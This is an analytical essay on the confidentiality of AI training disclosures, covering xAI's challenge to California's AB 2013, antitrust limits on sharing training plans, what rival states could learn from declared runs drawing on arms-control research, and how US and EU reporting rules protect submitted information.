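xAI has taken the argument for secrecy to court. In September 2024 California enacted Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since 2022. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) lists the required topics, of which there are twelve. They include who owns the datasets, how many data points they contain, whether the developer bought or licensed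 them, whether they include copyrighted material, and how the developer cleaned them. AB 2013 doesn't require developers to disclose compute or training dates, although they must give the dates when they first used each dataset, which could help a competitor work out when development began.

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, and a day later posted a short disclosure that it said gave away no trade secrets. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the state from enforcing the law against it while the case went on.

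xAI claimed trade secrets in three things: the sources of its datasets, their sizes, and its methods of cleaning them. A trade secret, under both Californian and federal law, is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has tried to keep secret. xAI argued that competitors who knew its sources would rush to acquire the ones they lacked. They could use the sizes to find gaps in their own collections, and the cleaning methods to see which data xAI thought most useful. Consumers, it said, care how well a model performs and would get little from technical details about data. As evidence that it had tried to keep these things secret, it described confidentiality agreements with all employees and access limits based on each person's role and project.

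The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property without paying for it, and the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property. xAI argued that AB 2013 would destroy its trade secrets without compensation. It also argued that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, and that terms such as "dataset" are too vague.

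California responds that the summaries are factual information about a product, which the state can require more easily than other kinds of speech. The state argues that they help people compare systems and see where biases or limitations might come from (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). Its lawyers also say the law requires only high-level descriptions, and that xAI hasn't identified any particular secret it would have to publish.

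Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's request for an injunction on 4 March 2026. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but found xAI's account too abstract. According to PPC Land, xAI had acknowledged that many AI companies use overlapping datasets, and hadn't alleged that its own were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. The judge also noted, on the question of vagueness, that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty.

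xAI came closest on free speech. The judge thought the law probably regulates commercial speech, so California has to show that it directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point, but an injunction requires a likelihood.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on 18 November 2026. The judges appeared sceptical of xAI's position and cited the court's recent rulings on laws about drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had some doubts about the state's position too. One of them, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court hadn't ruled by 28 November, and AB 2013 remains in force.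 The appeal concerns only the injunction, so even a defeat there would leave xAI free to bring better evidence to a trial.

One ruling the judges cited may matter for wider declarations. Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026) explains that on 9 November the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, but blocked requirements to report supply-chain emissions and to assess climate-related financial risks. By analogy, a state might find it easier to make a company publish its FLOP figure than its forecast of how dangerous a model will be. This is speculative because no court has considered such a law.

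### Would a summary reveal anything?

In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, Julius Hattingh (2026) of the research organisation LawAI doubts that complying with AB 2013 would harm xAI much. In Hattingh's example, xAI has invented a better rule for filtering data, and could disclose that it filters its data without disclosing the rule. It could also keep secret how it divides data between pre-training and post-training, which AB 2013 doesn't cover.

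The summaries that companies have posted support him. OpenAI's and xAI's are both too broad to help a competitor much. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's summary groups its data into sources such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data. The most specific detail that Popular AI picks out is that OpenAI began collecting data around 2018.

Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* goes further, arguing that xAI has to explain why it is different, since OpenAI and Anthropic complied without suing or any apparent difficulty. This is a fair argument about the summaries those companies posted. It doesn't show that a more detailed summary would be harmless, and xAI fears that California will ask for one. On appeal, xAI has argued that competitors could learn what to collect from even a partial list of sources. That would be plausible if the list named individual websites or licensors.

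The state faces a difficulty because a summary too vague to help a competitor doesn't help many other people either. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on one of her drawings. The summary might give her a source and a range of dates to check, but not a searchable list of works.

Hattingh suggests that disclosure to regulators might serve some of the public interest with less risk to secrets. It might also avoid part of the constitutional problem. Judge Bernal treated AB 2013 as a requirement to speak directly to the public, as distinct from a requirement to report to the government. Courts in the Ninth Circuit generally review requirements to speak to the public more strictly, unless the speech is commercial.

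### Why competitors can't simply tell each other

Showing most of a declaration only to a few trusted competitors would be legally worse than showing it to the public or the government, though a company might prefer it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts may treat an exchange of future plans as evidence of such an agreement. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines are stricter still about competitors exchanging their intentions on future prices or output.

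Companies can coordinate without discussing prices. Suppose two leading developers both hope to launch in the autumn, and neither knows the other's date. Each has a reason to hurry and to keep its current prices low, in case the other launches first. If they exchange declarations and find that neither run will finish before October, both can keep prices higher over the summer, at their customers' expense. The usual worry about declared dates is the opposite, that competitors will rush to beat them. Either could happen, depending on whether the companies expect to gain more from a short lead or from competing less.

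In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that companies could generally exchange technical information about cyber threats, such as the signatures of an attack. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* contrasts this with information about prices, output, customers, costs and strategic plans, and adds that the 2014 statement doesn't necessarily settle whether AI companies may coordinate on capabilities or release timing. Belfield notes that competition authorities sometimes treat release dates and cost structures as sensitive. The dates, compute and cluster details in a declaration reveal both, so a warning about an attempt to steal a model's weights would be much safer to share.

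Belfield argues that information given to a government, or published for everyone, shouldn't raise competition concerns. His argument is strong for governments. If each company reports separately to a regulator that keeps the reports apart, competitors learn nothing they could use to coordinate. But the regulator would raise the same concerns if it passed one company's dates to another.

Publication is less safe than he suggests, at least when it is voluntary. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers sued the companies. They claim that these public statements made up most of an illegal agreement, which would reduce the value of their subscriptions (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).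 They don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). In November the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, 2026).

The suit may fail, but it shows that competitors can face a claim of collusion over their public statements. A company that declares its dates because the law requires it is in a better position, since its declaration doesn't suggest that it has an agreement with anyone. Voluntary schemes such as the Seoul commitments offer less protection. The risk would be greatest if companies agreed to slow down and used declarations to check on one another. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat such a deal as an agreement to restrict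 output.

Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety conversations. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI says it can discuss safety with Anthropic and Google without a waiver. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* describes a bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal their technology, a list that doesn't include training schedules or budgets.

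### Secrecy for other reasons

A company may call a fact commercially sensitive when it is really worried about a lawsuit or having to give an embarrassing answer about safety. This is a reasonable suspicion about training data, because a list of sources that would help a competitor could also help a copyright holder. But the commercial worry can be real too, and an outsider usually can't tell which worry led the company to make the claim.

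Courts can keep training data from competitors while still letting people with a legal claim inspect it. xAI cites an order in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright case brought by authors, as evidence that judges recognise the commercial value of training data. The order set terms on which the authors' lawyers could inspect OpenAI's data without making it public.

Commercial secrecy is a weaker excuse for withholding details of safety testing. The names of outside testers, and how many weeks they will have, tell competitors very little about costs or methods. Belfield points out that if a company said it had hired no outside testers, or had given them too little time, people might reasonably ask how rigorous its testing was. If a company withholds these details, people may suspect that its testing arrangements are poor.

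A government can test a claim of commercial sensitivity by offering to keep the company's report confidential. A company that fears only its competitors should accept, whereas one that fears liability will still object to telling a government that might investigate it. The test isn't conclusive, because a company that is honestly worried about competitors may also object if it doubts that the government can keep a secret.

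## What would rival states learn, and when would they refuse to declare?

A company can go to court if its own government misuses what it reports, but a country that reports to a rival has no such protection. The rival may be the government it fears most, and may act on anything it learns.

### What a declaration shows about a country

Estimates of a country's chip stock count the chips it has obtained, including any that are broken, in storage or scattered among small users. A declared training run shows how many chips the country can get to work together. If a Chinese developer declared the imaginary company's 100-day run, a rival could infer that it had about 145,000 H100-equivalents working together. That is about 5% of ChinaTalk's estimate for the whole country, so one declaration would reveal little about the total. Declarations of every large run would reveal more, because an analyst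 could add up the compute used in overlapping runs to see how much the country can devote to training at once.

A rival would also learn something about the quality of the hardware. If the developer declared using 200,000 chips as fast as an H100, the rival could work out that the run achieved 29% utilisation. A series of such figures for runs on Huawei chips would show whether Chinese engineers were getting better at running large clusters of them, which satellite images cannot show.

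Declaring the type of chip could be awkward for China, because smuggled chips and chips rented abroad probably make up a large part of its compute. If China declared a run on smuggled Nvidia chips, it would admit that its companies had evaded American export controls and give American investigators a lead on the suppliers. Declaring a run on chips rented abroad would show American officials which arrangement to ban. Leaving out the chip type might not hide the use of foreign chips, since a run too large for any known cluster of Huawei chips would suggest it.

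Governments, like competing companies, could use declared compute and expected capability to judge how far apart two developers are. A country that turned out to be further behind than its rival had thought would lose bargaining power, while one that turned out to be closer might face tighter export controls.

Declarations might also expose projects that a government runs or pays for. A very large run on a cluster that belonged to no known company would suggest a state project. A government could leave such runs out of its declarations, but *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on devices that could verify how AI chips are used, suggests that checking government and military projects could be even more important than checking commercial ones. States could agree more easily on declarations that covered only companies, but these would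 omit the projects a rival worries about most.

### Declared times and places

Outsiders can already find most large American data centres, so the dates in a declaration would be the most useful items for a saboteur. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a government might want to sabotage a rival's training run because it would see an attempt to build *superintelligence*, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, as a threat to its survival. The rival could use such a system to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and put everyone in danger. Other states would therefore try to disable the project before it was finished, through anything from covert interference to, in the extreme case, physical attack. If every state expects this, none should dare to try building superintelligence. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured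 AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in a state of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says only that MAIM may be the default, and adds that the threat of sabotage might lead countries to avoid provocative projects. The evidence comes from other fields. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, but nobody knows how readily states would attack a large AI project.

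A rival that wanted to sabotage a training run could use its declared end date to work out how much time was left. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, an article on how technology affects arms control, describes a similar problem with military bases. Better inspection methods can't remove the risk of revealing where the bases are, because a rival needs the same information to check them as to attack them. States could avoid this problem with end dates by declaring them after the run is over, when they are no longer useful to a saboteur.

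Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless want more transparency. They argue that a state can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, and that inspections would spare data centres that only serve consumers. A declaration that a site was answering customers' questions might therefore protect it if the rival could check the claim.

This gives states a reason to declare harmless runs and hide threatening ones, the ones an agreement most needs to cover. A government might still declare a threatening run if it expected the rival to find out anyway, because being caught hiding it would look worse. Hendrycks and colleagues consider espionage against AI projects relatively easy. If they are right, the rival could learn a run's dates without a declaration, so declaring them would add little risk. Declared dates would help a saboteur most where spying is hard, but there a government also has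 a better chance of hiding the run and escaping sabotage.

### How much monitoring a deal can bear

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman explain more generally when states refuse to be transparent. Arms races are expensive, and two rivals could often save money by agreeing to leave the balance of power where it is. Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of cheating, the usual explanation, doesn't fully explain why they don't, because a state that wants to prove it isn't cheating can let its rival in to look.

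In their model, state A watches state B, which might arm. In each period, A either starts a conflict or offers B a share of what they are disputing. A conflict can be any costly response, including a war or an arms race. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, by admitting inspectors or reporting information, and whether to accept the offer. It then decides whether to invest in arms. Investing costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If B succeeds, everyone can see it. If B fails, A detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when B is open.

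Without a deal, B arms, and A either tolerates this or starts a conflict. A deal avoids those costs and so creates a saving, S, which A can use to reward B for complying. B won't cheat in secret if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

G is how much better off B would be if it were newly armed than if it were punished for cheating. δ is a little less than 1 because B values the future slightly less than the present. The left side is the reward B expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it expects to gain from arming, minus the cost.

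Suppose that secret arming succeeds one time in ten and costs 1 unit, that success would leave B 50 units better off than punishment would, and that the deal saves 10 units. If δ is close enough to 1 to ignore, the right side is 4 and the left side is 10 × (0.1 + 0.9τ), so the chance of detection must be at least one in three. If success would leave B 80 units better off than punishment would, the chance of detection must be at least two in three. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

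They also find a maximum level of monitoring. Monitoring can reveal things that help A in a conflict, such as where B is weak. A deal has to give A at least as much as it could get by starting a conflict while B is open to monitoring, and give B at least as much as it could get by shutting out the monitors and arming. The more A learns, the more it could gain from a conflict, and above some level of monitoring these two amounts add up to more than there is to share. No deal is possible if the minimum is above this maximum. In the example, if the maximum were a one-half chance of detection, a deal would be possible when success was worth 50 units but not when it was worth 80.

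In the model, if monitoring revealed only whether B was arming, the two sides could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because B would allow more monitoring until A was satisfied. Fear of cheating therefore prevents a deal only when B also fears what A will do with whatever else monitoring reveals. This is why researchers such as Baker and colleagues put so much effort into verification methods that protect both company and state secrets.

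Coe and Vaynman mention that voluntary reports can let a reader infer things the reporting state never disclosed. For example, a rival might infer the quality of a country's chips from its declared runs. They also assume that a state will already have revealed anything it benefits from revealing. If so, an agreement would mostly bring out facts that a state had a reason to hide. These could include strengths as well as weaknesses, since a state may hide a strength that its opponent could counter if it knew about it.

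The model assumes that monitoring never raises a false alarm, though Coe and Vaynman say that a modest number of false alarms wouldn't change the results much. A bigger difference between the model and AI is that a training-run declaration can be a lie. If nobody can check a declaration, it does little to reassure the recipient and so could fail to meet the transparency requirement, but its true parts can still endanger the country that made it by helping a saboteur or an intelligence agency.

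### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three historical periods. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to confirm that Iraq was giving up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003 partly for that reason.

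Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein had a different reason to obstruct inspections. The United States was helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him while UN inspectors were visiting the places where he was most vulnerable. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office had concealed the weapons programmes, but it was also responsible for his personal safety. Almost all the obstructed visits were to sites of this kind. The CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Captured recordings of Saddam's meetings include discussions of how agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

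The account of the CIA's role comes from a 2018 article by Gregory Koblentz, who also found no evidence for the common view that Saddam wanted to keep Iran guessing about his weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the war would have been avoided without the trade-off, which goes further than this evidence. The recordings support the narrower conclusion that a government with no banned weapons may still refuse to prove that it has none. If a government refused to declare its training runs, a rival could make the same mistake and assume that it was hiding one.

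Between the world wars, the great powers limited their largest warships but not their armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow the work without any inspections. Aircraft were harder to limit because a factory that made commercial planes could soon be making bombers. Inspections could have dealt with this, and the Allies had already used them to enforce the limits on Germany's forces after the First World War. But Britain didn't want its own forces inspected. It had promised to help defend France against Germany, and inspectors would have seen how little it had to fight with. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard". The United States worried about what Japan might learn about American defences in the Philippines.

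Britain's reason could apply to a country whose AI industry is weaker than others believe. Such a country would lose by declaring honestly, even if it had no plans to cheat, because its influence over allies and rivals might depend on their overestimating it.

A 1951 CIA report noted that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also reveal more about American ones. Most later agreements covered only weapons that each side could count for itself. The main exception was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of missiles small and mobile enough to escape satellites. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept them either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about its stealth technology and industrial processes. The two governments settled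 on narrower inspections. At one production site, for example, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the plant was banned, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

Soviet leaders had also come to think that their military opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and that exposing these might embarrass the generals but would barely affect the balance of power. This complicates Coe and Vaynman's evidence, much of which consists of officials saying that inspections would endanger national security. Some of those officials may have had other motives, as companies may when they call a fact commercially sensitive.

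The arms races in these three settings account for about 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The trade-off may not have caused all of that spending, since the rivals had many other reasons not to trust each other. But similar fears in such different settings suggest the problem is common.

Moderate spying doesn't always prevent a deal. According to *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, American and Soviet inspection teams routinely included an intelligence component, and each side quietly accepted this. Saddam Hussein had more to fear than either superpower did, because what inspectors learned could have led to his death.

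Coe and Vaynman also expect open societies to find arms control easier. The United States thought its openness put it at a disadvantage because Soviet analysts could learn from newspapers what American analysts could learn only through inspections. It therefore pressed for inspections, and the Soviet Union resisted them. Training-run declarations could divide the United States and China in a similar way, with China more reluctant, because outsiders already know far more about American data centres than about Chinese ones.

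### Applying this to data centres

Some technologies make the trade-off worse than others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, compare 24 military technologies and argue that two properties matter most. The first is *distinguishability*, or how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. States need more monitoring when the two are hard to tell apart. The second is *integration*, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If it is widely used, inspectors who come to look at one thing are likely to learn about many others.

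| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships, aircraft: states rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections |
| **Military and civilian uses hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: states accept intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

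Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone". The superpowers repeatedly failed to ban anti-satellite weapons, for example, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Inspections might have shown whether a spacecraft was meant for repair or sabotage, but the Reagan administration thought they would reveal too much about other American space systems. The one agreement in this corner, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems.

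Nuclear power shows why integration matters. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so outsiders need to inspect it closely. But inspecting the plant reveals little about the country's tanks or aircraft. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use inspectors for industrial espionage. They also saw that inspections would let the Soviets confirm that West Germany wasn't building a bomb, which would give the Soviets less reason to attack.

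Vaynman and Volpe compared only weapons and the vehicles that carry them, not components such as microprocessors, so applying their scheme to data centres means extending it. They judge distinguishability partly by physical appearance, and a building full of AI chips looks much the same whether its customers are military or civilian. They also consider how a technology is developed, where it is deployed and how quickly a civilian version can become a military one. Developers use the same chips and much of the same software for civilian and military models. A military could put its models in separate buildings, but a company could switch a cluster between civilian and military use by loading different software, far faster than an interwar factory could switch from airliners to bombers.

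Integration is also a problem at data centres, where companies train models, do research and serve customers, possibly including armed forces. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues warn in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) that inspectors checking only a claim about compute could still learn what hardware a data centre contains, where it is vulnerable and what security systems protect it. They are less worried about rivals jointly developing ways to confirm how much compute a training run used, because they think this work would be unlikely to advance the most capable AI.

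Data centres therefore seem to belong in the dead zone on both properties. Vaynman and Volpe reach the same conclusion about AI as a whole, and suggest that states agree on how to use it instead of limiting who may have it. They admit that states could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

That verdict concerns agreements on the military uses of AI, though. A limit on training compute would apply to civilian and military models alike, so an inspector wouldn't need to know what a model was for. The inspector would still need to tell one enormous training run from thousands of smaller experiments, or from a busy day of answering customers. This may be easier than determining a model's purpose, but nobody can do it from overhead images alone.

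A dispute about Cold War arms control bears on whether better satellites would help verify limits on training runs. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but agreed to limit missiles in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on changes in the rockets. American intelligence had found the main Soviet space-launch sites by 1962, but missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch facilities. By the early 1970s, missiles were in underground silos and space rockets looked different. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, sharper images of data centres won't be enough to verify a limit on training runs unless developers also do their largest runs in data centres that look different from the others.

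### Would separate training clusters help?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) propose something close to this. They think states could control the development of superintelligence, though probably not AI in general, because AI's military and civilian uses are too hard to separate. With current methods, superintelligence would require the very largest data centres, which are easy to see. And since it doesn't yet exist, no economy or army depends on it. A country could therefore keep the clusters that might train it separate from those that run AI for its armed forces, and let inspectors visit the training clusters without learning about the military ones.

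Separating AI training from military computing would deal with a problem like the one in Iraq, where the sites inspectors needed to see also held unrelated secrets. It might not cost much if a government planned for it when building new sites. But chips reserved for training can't serve military users between runs, which would be a serious loss in a crisis, when a government would be most tempted to abandon the arrangement.

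Separating military from civilian computing would not protect secrets about the training run itself. Inspectors at a cluster with no military users could still learn how efficient the developer's methods were and when the run would end. The finished model might also be useful to the armed forces, even if they ran it elsewhere. For a government that fears sabotage or losing its lead, these facts may matter more than any military work nearby.

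The argument also depends on the largest runs staying large and in one place. Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that control would become harder if developers could spread a run over many sites or better algorithms greatly reduced the compute it needed. Both changes have begun. OpenAI spread the GPT-4.5 run over several clusters and very likely used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. These changes make it less safe to assume that the most dangerous run will be in the largest facility, though they don't prove that someone could build superintelligence in an inconspicuous place.

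Katzke and Futerman also reply that verification needn't be very good. They see the race as a *trust dilemma*, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. In their illustration, both countries get 10 if they hold back and 1 if they race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. On those numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. Even poor monitoring could provide that much confidence.

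The result depends heavily on the value of 2 given to racing alone. Katzke and Futerman set it low because they think racing alone would risk war, loss of control over the AI, and a dangerous concentration of power at home. A government that valued racing alone at 8 would hold back only if it saw at least a one-in-three chance that its rival would too. If it valued racing alone at more than 10, it would race even if it was sure that its rival wouldn't, unless it expected the rival to catch it in time to respond.

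This is also where Katzke and Futerman are hardest to reconcile with Coe and Vaynman. Katzke and Futerman argue that the danger of a race makes a treaty so valuable that states would accept some risk to their secrets. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a larger saving does make cheating easier to deter. But Katzke and Futerman also assume, as people who favour racing do, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. A government that expected to keep that advantage would gain more by cheating, so a deal would need more monitoring. It would also gain more by expelling the inspectors, so a deal could withstand less monitoring. The range between these two amounts therefore widens or narrows depending on how far governments believe that the winner would be in danger too, and neither work shows that they believe this.

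Finally, inspecting known training clusters doesn't reveal unknown ones. Katzke and Futerman reply that a country could hardly hide a data centre large enough to train superintelligence. Satellites would probably find the building, but the country could call it an ordinary commercial site. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes a partial remedy, in which inspectors could check that every publicly available model came from a declared and verified run. A company selling a secretly trained model would then have trouble explaining where it came from. But a government could use such a model without releasing it, and the paper warns that governments could keep racing in secret.

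## How do AI reporting laws protect what companies submit?

Few laws require a developer to report a training run to its own government. Most of the information governments collect is about finished models or accidents. The United States came closest to a general system of declarations in 2024 but abandoned it within a year. The European Union's AI Act, which is in force, requires companies to record a run's compute and duration, mostly so that regulators can see these records on request.

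| Regime | Compute or dates of a run? | Who sees the details | What the public sees | Penalty for an official who leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US proposed rule, 2024 (never took effect) | Notice of runs above 10²⁶ FLOP planned in the next six months | Commerce Department | Nothing | Up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both |
| EU AI Act | Notice above 10²⁵ FLOP; compute and training time on request | The Commission's AI Office and national authorities | List of models; summary of training data | Mainly disciplinary |
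| California's SB 53 | No | Office of Emergency Services | Safety framework; report on each released model | None in the act itself |
| China's filing rules | Not in the national rules | Cyberspace Administration | Register of algorithms and services | Set by other laws |
| US order, June 2026 | No, only access to models before release | Security agencies | Nothing | Set by general federal law |

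### The American reports of 2024

Executive Order 14110 required AI companies to report to the government under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. The Biden administration described the reports as a way to know that models were safe before release (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). The Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists what else the order covered, including current and planned training, the ownership of model weights, and the security around both. Owners of very large clusters also had to report their location and total computing power. The Commerce Department began collecting this information through a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024.

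In September 2024 the department proposed making the reports quarterly. A company would email its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) each quarter if it was conducting a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP or planned to within six months. BIS would reply with detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. BIS thought that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds.

The first email didn't have to give a start date, but anyone who read a series of these emails could have estimated one. They were due in the middle of January, April, July and October. Suppose the imaginary company has long planned to start its 100-day run on 1 March. Its July email, which covers the six months to 15 January, wouldn't include the run, but its October email, which covers the period to 15 April, would. Someone who read both would know four and a half months ahead that the run was planned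 to start between mid-January and mid-April. A company that reported once and then had nothing planned would have had to confirm this for seven quarters, so the reader would also learn when a competitor had no large run coming.

The secrecy rules came from the Defense Production Act. Bureau of Industry and Security regulations treat every survey answer as confidential, whether or not the company requests it. Under the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, an official who wilfully discloses an answer faces up to a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. A company that wilfully refuses to answer faces the same maximum penalties. The Trade Secrets Act, which covers federal employees generally, adds dismissal.

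Prison may deter an official from selling a report, but these penalties don't help a company once its plans have leaked. The Defense Production Act also punishes only wilful disclosure, so an official who carelessly let a hacker in wouldn't be committing this offence. And the head of BIS can release a report after deciding that keeping it secret would be contrary to the interests of national defence, regardless of the company's losses.

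It is unclear how widely a report could be shared within the government. A paragraph that Congress added in 1953 and later removed barred officials from giving certain price-control records even to other federal agencies. The remaining text forbids disclosure but doesn't specify whether sharing with another agency counts as disclosure.

Under the BIS regulations, companies can't protect information by giving only totals where the survey requires specifics, because that counts as a failure to comply. A confidentiality agreement with a customer or supplier doesn't excuse such a failure.

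The industry mostly accepted the promise of confidentiality but questioned how BIS would keep it. The trade association CCIA (2024) wanted the rule to spell out its security protocols, collect as little data as possible and provide a safer channel than email. It also wanted an explicit exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records. The Act already exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, so an explicit exemption would mainly have saved companies from arguing over each request. Another association, SIIA (2024), asked how BIS would store and protect the data.

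The objection to email was sound. In 2023, hackers whom the US government linked to China read the email of Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary. BIS itself called the information "extremely sensitive" and invited suggestions for how to collect it.

Complaints about the workload were weaker. SIIA called quarterly reports a significant burden, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) recommended annual reports instead. BIS estimated that the reports would take all companies combined 5,000 hours a year. If fifteen companies reported, each would spend about 330 hours, or two months of one person's work, while their training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Annual reporting could also let a 100-day run start and finish before BIS learned of it, unless companies had to report their plans for the whole year.

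*Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, asked for more reporting rather than less. It proposed fuller quarterly reports, a confidential channel for employees and a registry of chips. The registry would have helped BIS check what companies told it, but it would also have made BIS's records a more attractive target for spies.

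The order, which GovInfo publishes, also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules for foreign resellers of American cloud computing. The resellers would have to verify their foreign customers and keep records of their names, means of payment and internet addresses. Such records might have helped officials trace a rented training run to a Chinese developer without any declaration from China.

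The proposal was still unfinished in November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the instruction to collect reports. Those already submitted should have remained confidential, because their protection comes from the Defense Production Act. However, neither the Act's confidentiality clause nor the BIS survey regulations require the bureau to delete reports once the reason for collecting them is gone.

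### Precise figures for Brussels, ranges for everyone else

Under Article 52 of the EU's AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or of learning that it will. The imaginary run would pass that total after two days. The company would have known this when it planned the run, so its deadline could fall before training starts. This makes Article 52 the closest thing in current law to advance notice of a run. The notification has to show that the model meets the threshold. The article doesn't mention start or end dates, though the date of the notification hints at when the run takes place.

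The Commission must publish a list of the models it considers to pose systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. Competitors shouldn't learn much about compute from the list alone, because a model belongs on it whether it barely passes 10²⁵ FLOP or was trained with fifty times as much.

The Act also requires companies to keep technical documentation that includes a model's training compute and training time, and to give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 provides a standard form for this documentation. The AI Office can get the compute to two significant figures, but national authorities get only the order of magnitude, and a range for the training time, such as three to six months.

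This reduces what a leak from a national authority could reveal. If a thief learned only that the imaginary run took somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, they could estimate its cost only as between about $140 million and $1.4 billion, rather than $700 million. A thief who got into the AI Office's files could still calculate the $700 million figure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code. Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety, so neither has agreed to use the form, but the Act's own documentation requirements still apply to them.

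Article 78 of the EU AI Act allows officials to request only strictly necessary information and requires them to protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it when they no longer need it. BIS's survey regulations don't require deletion. Article 78 also allows the Commission and national governments to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under agreements that guarantee adequate confidentiality. This could one day help governments exchange declarations, but a company that reports to the Commission can't be sure its information will stay in the EU.

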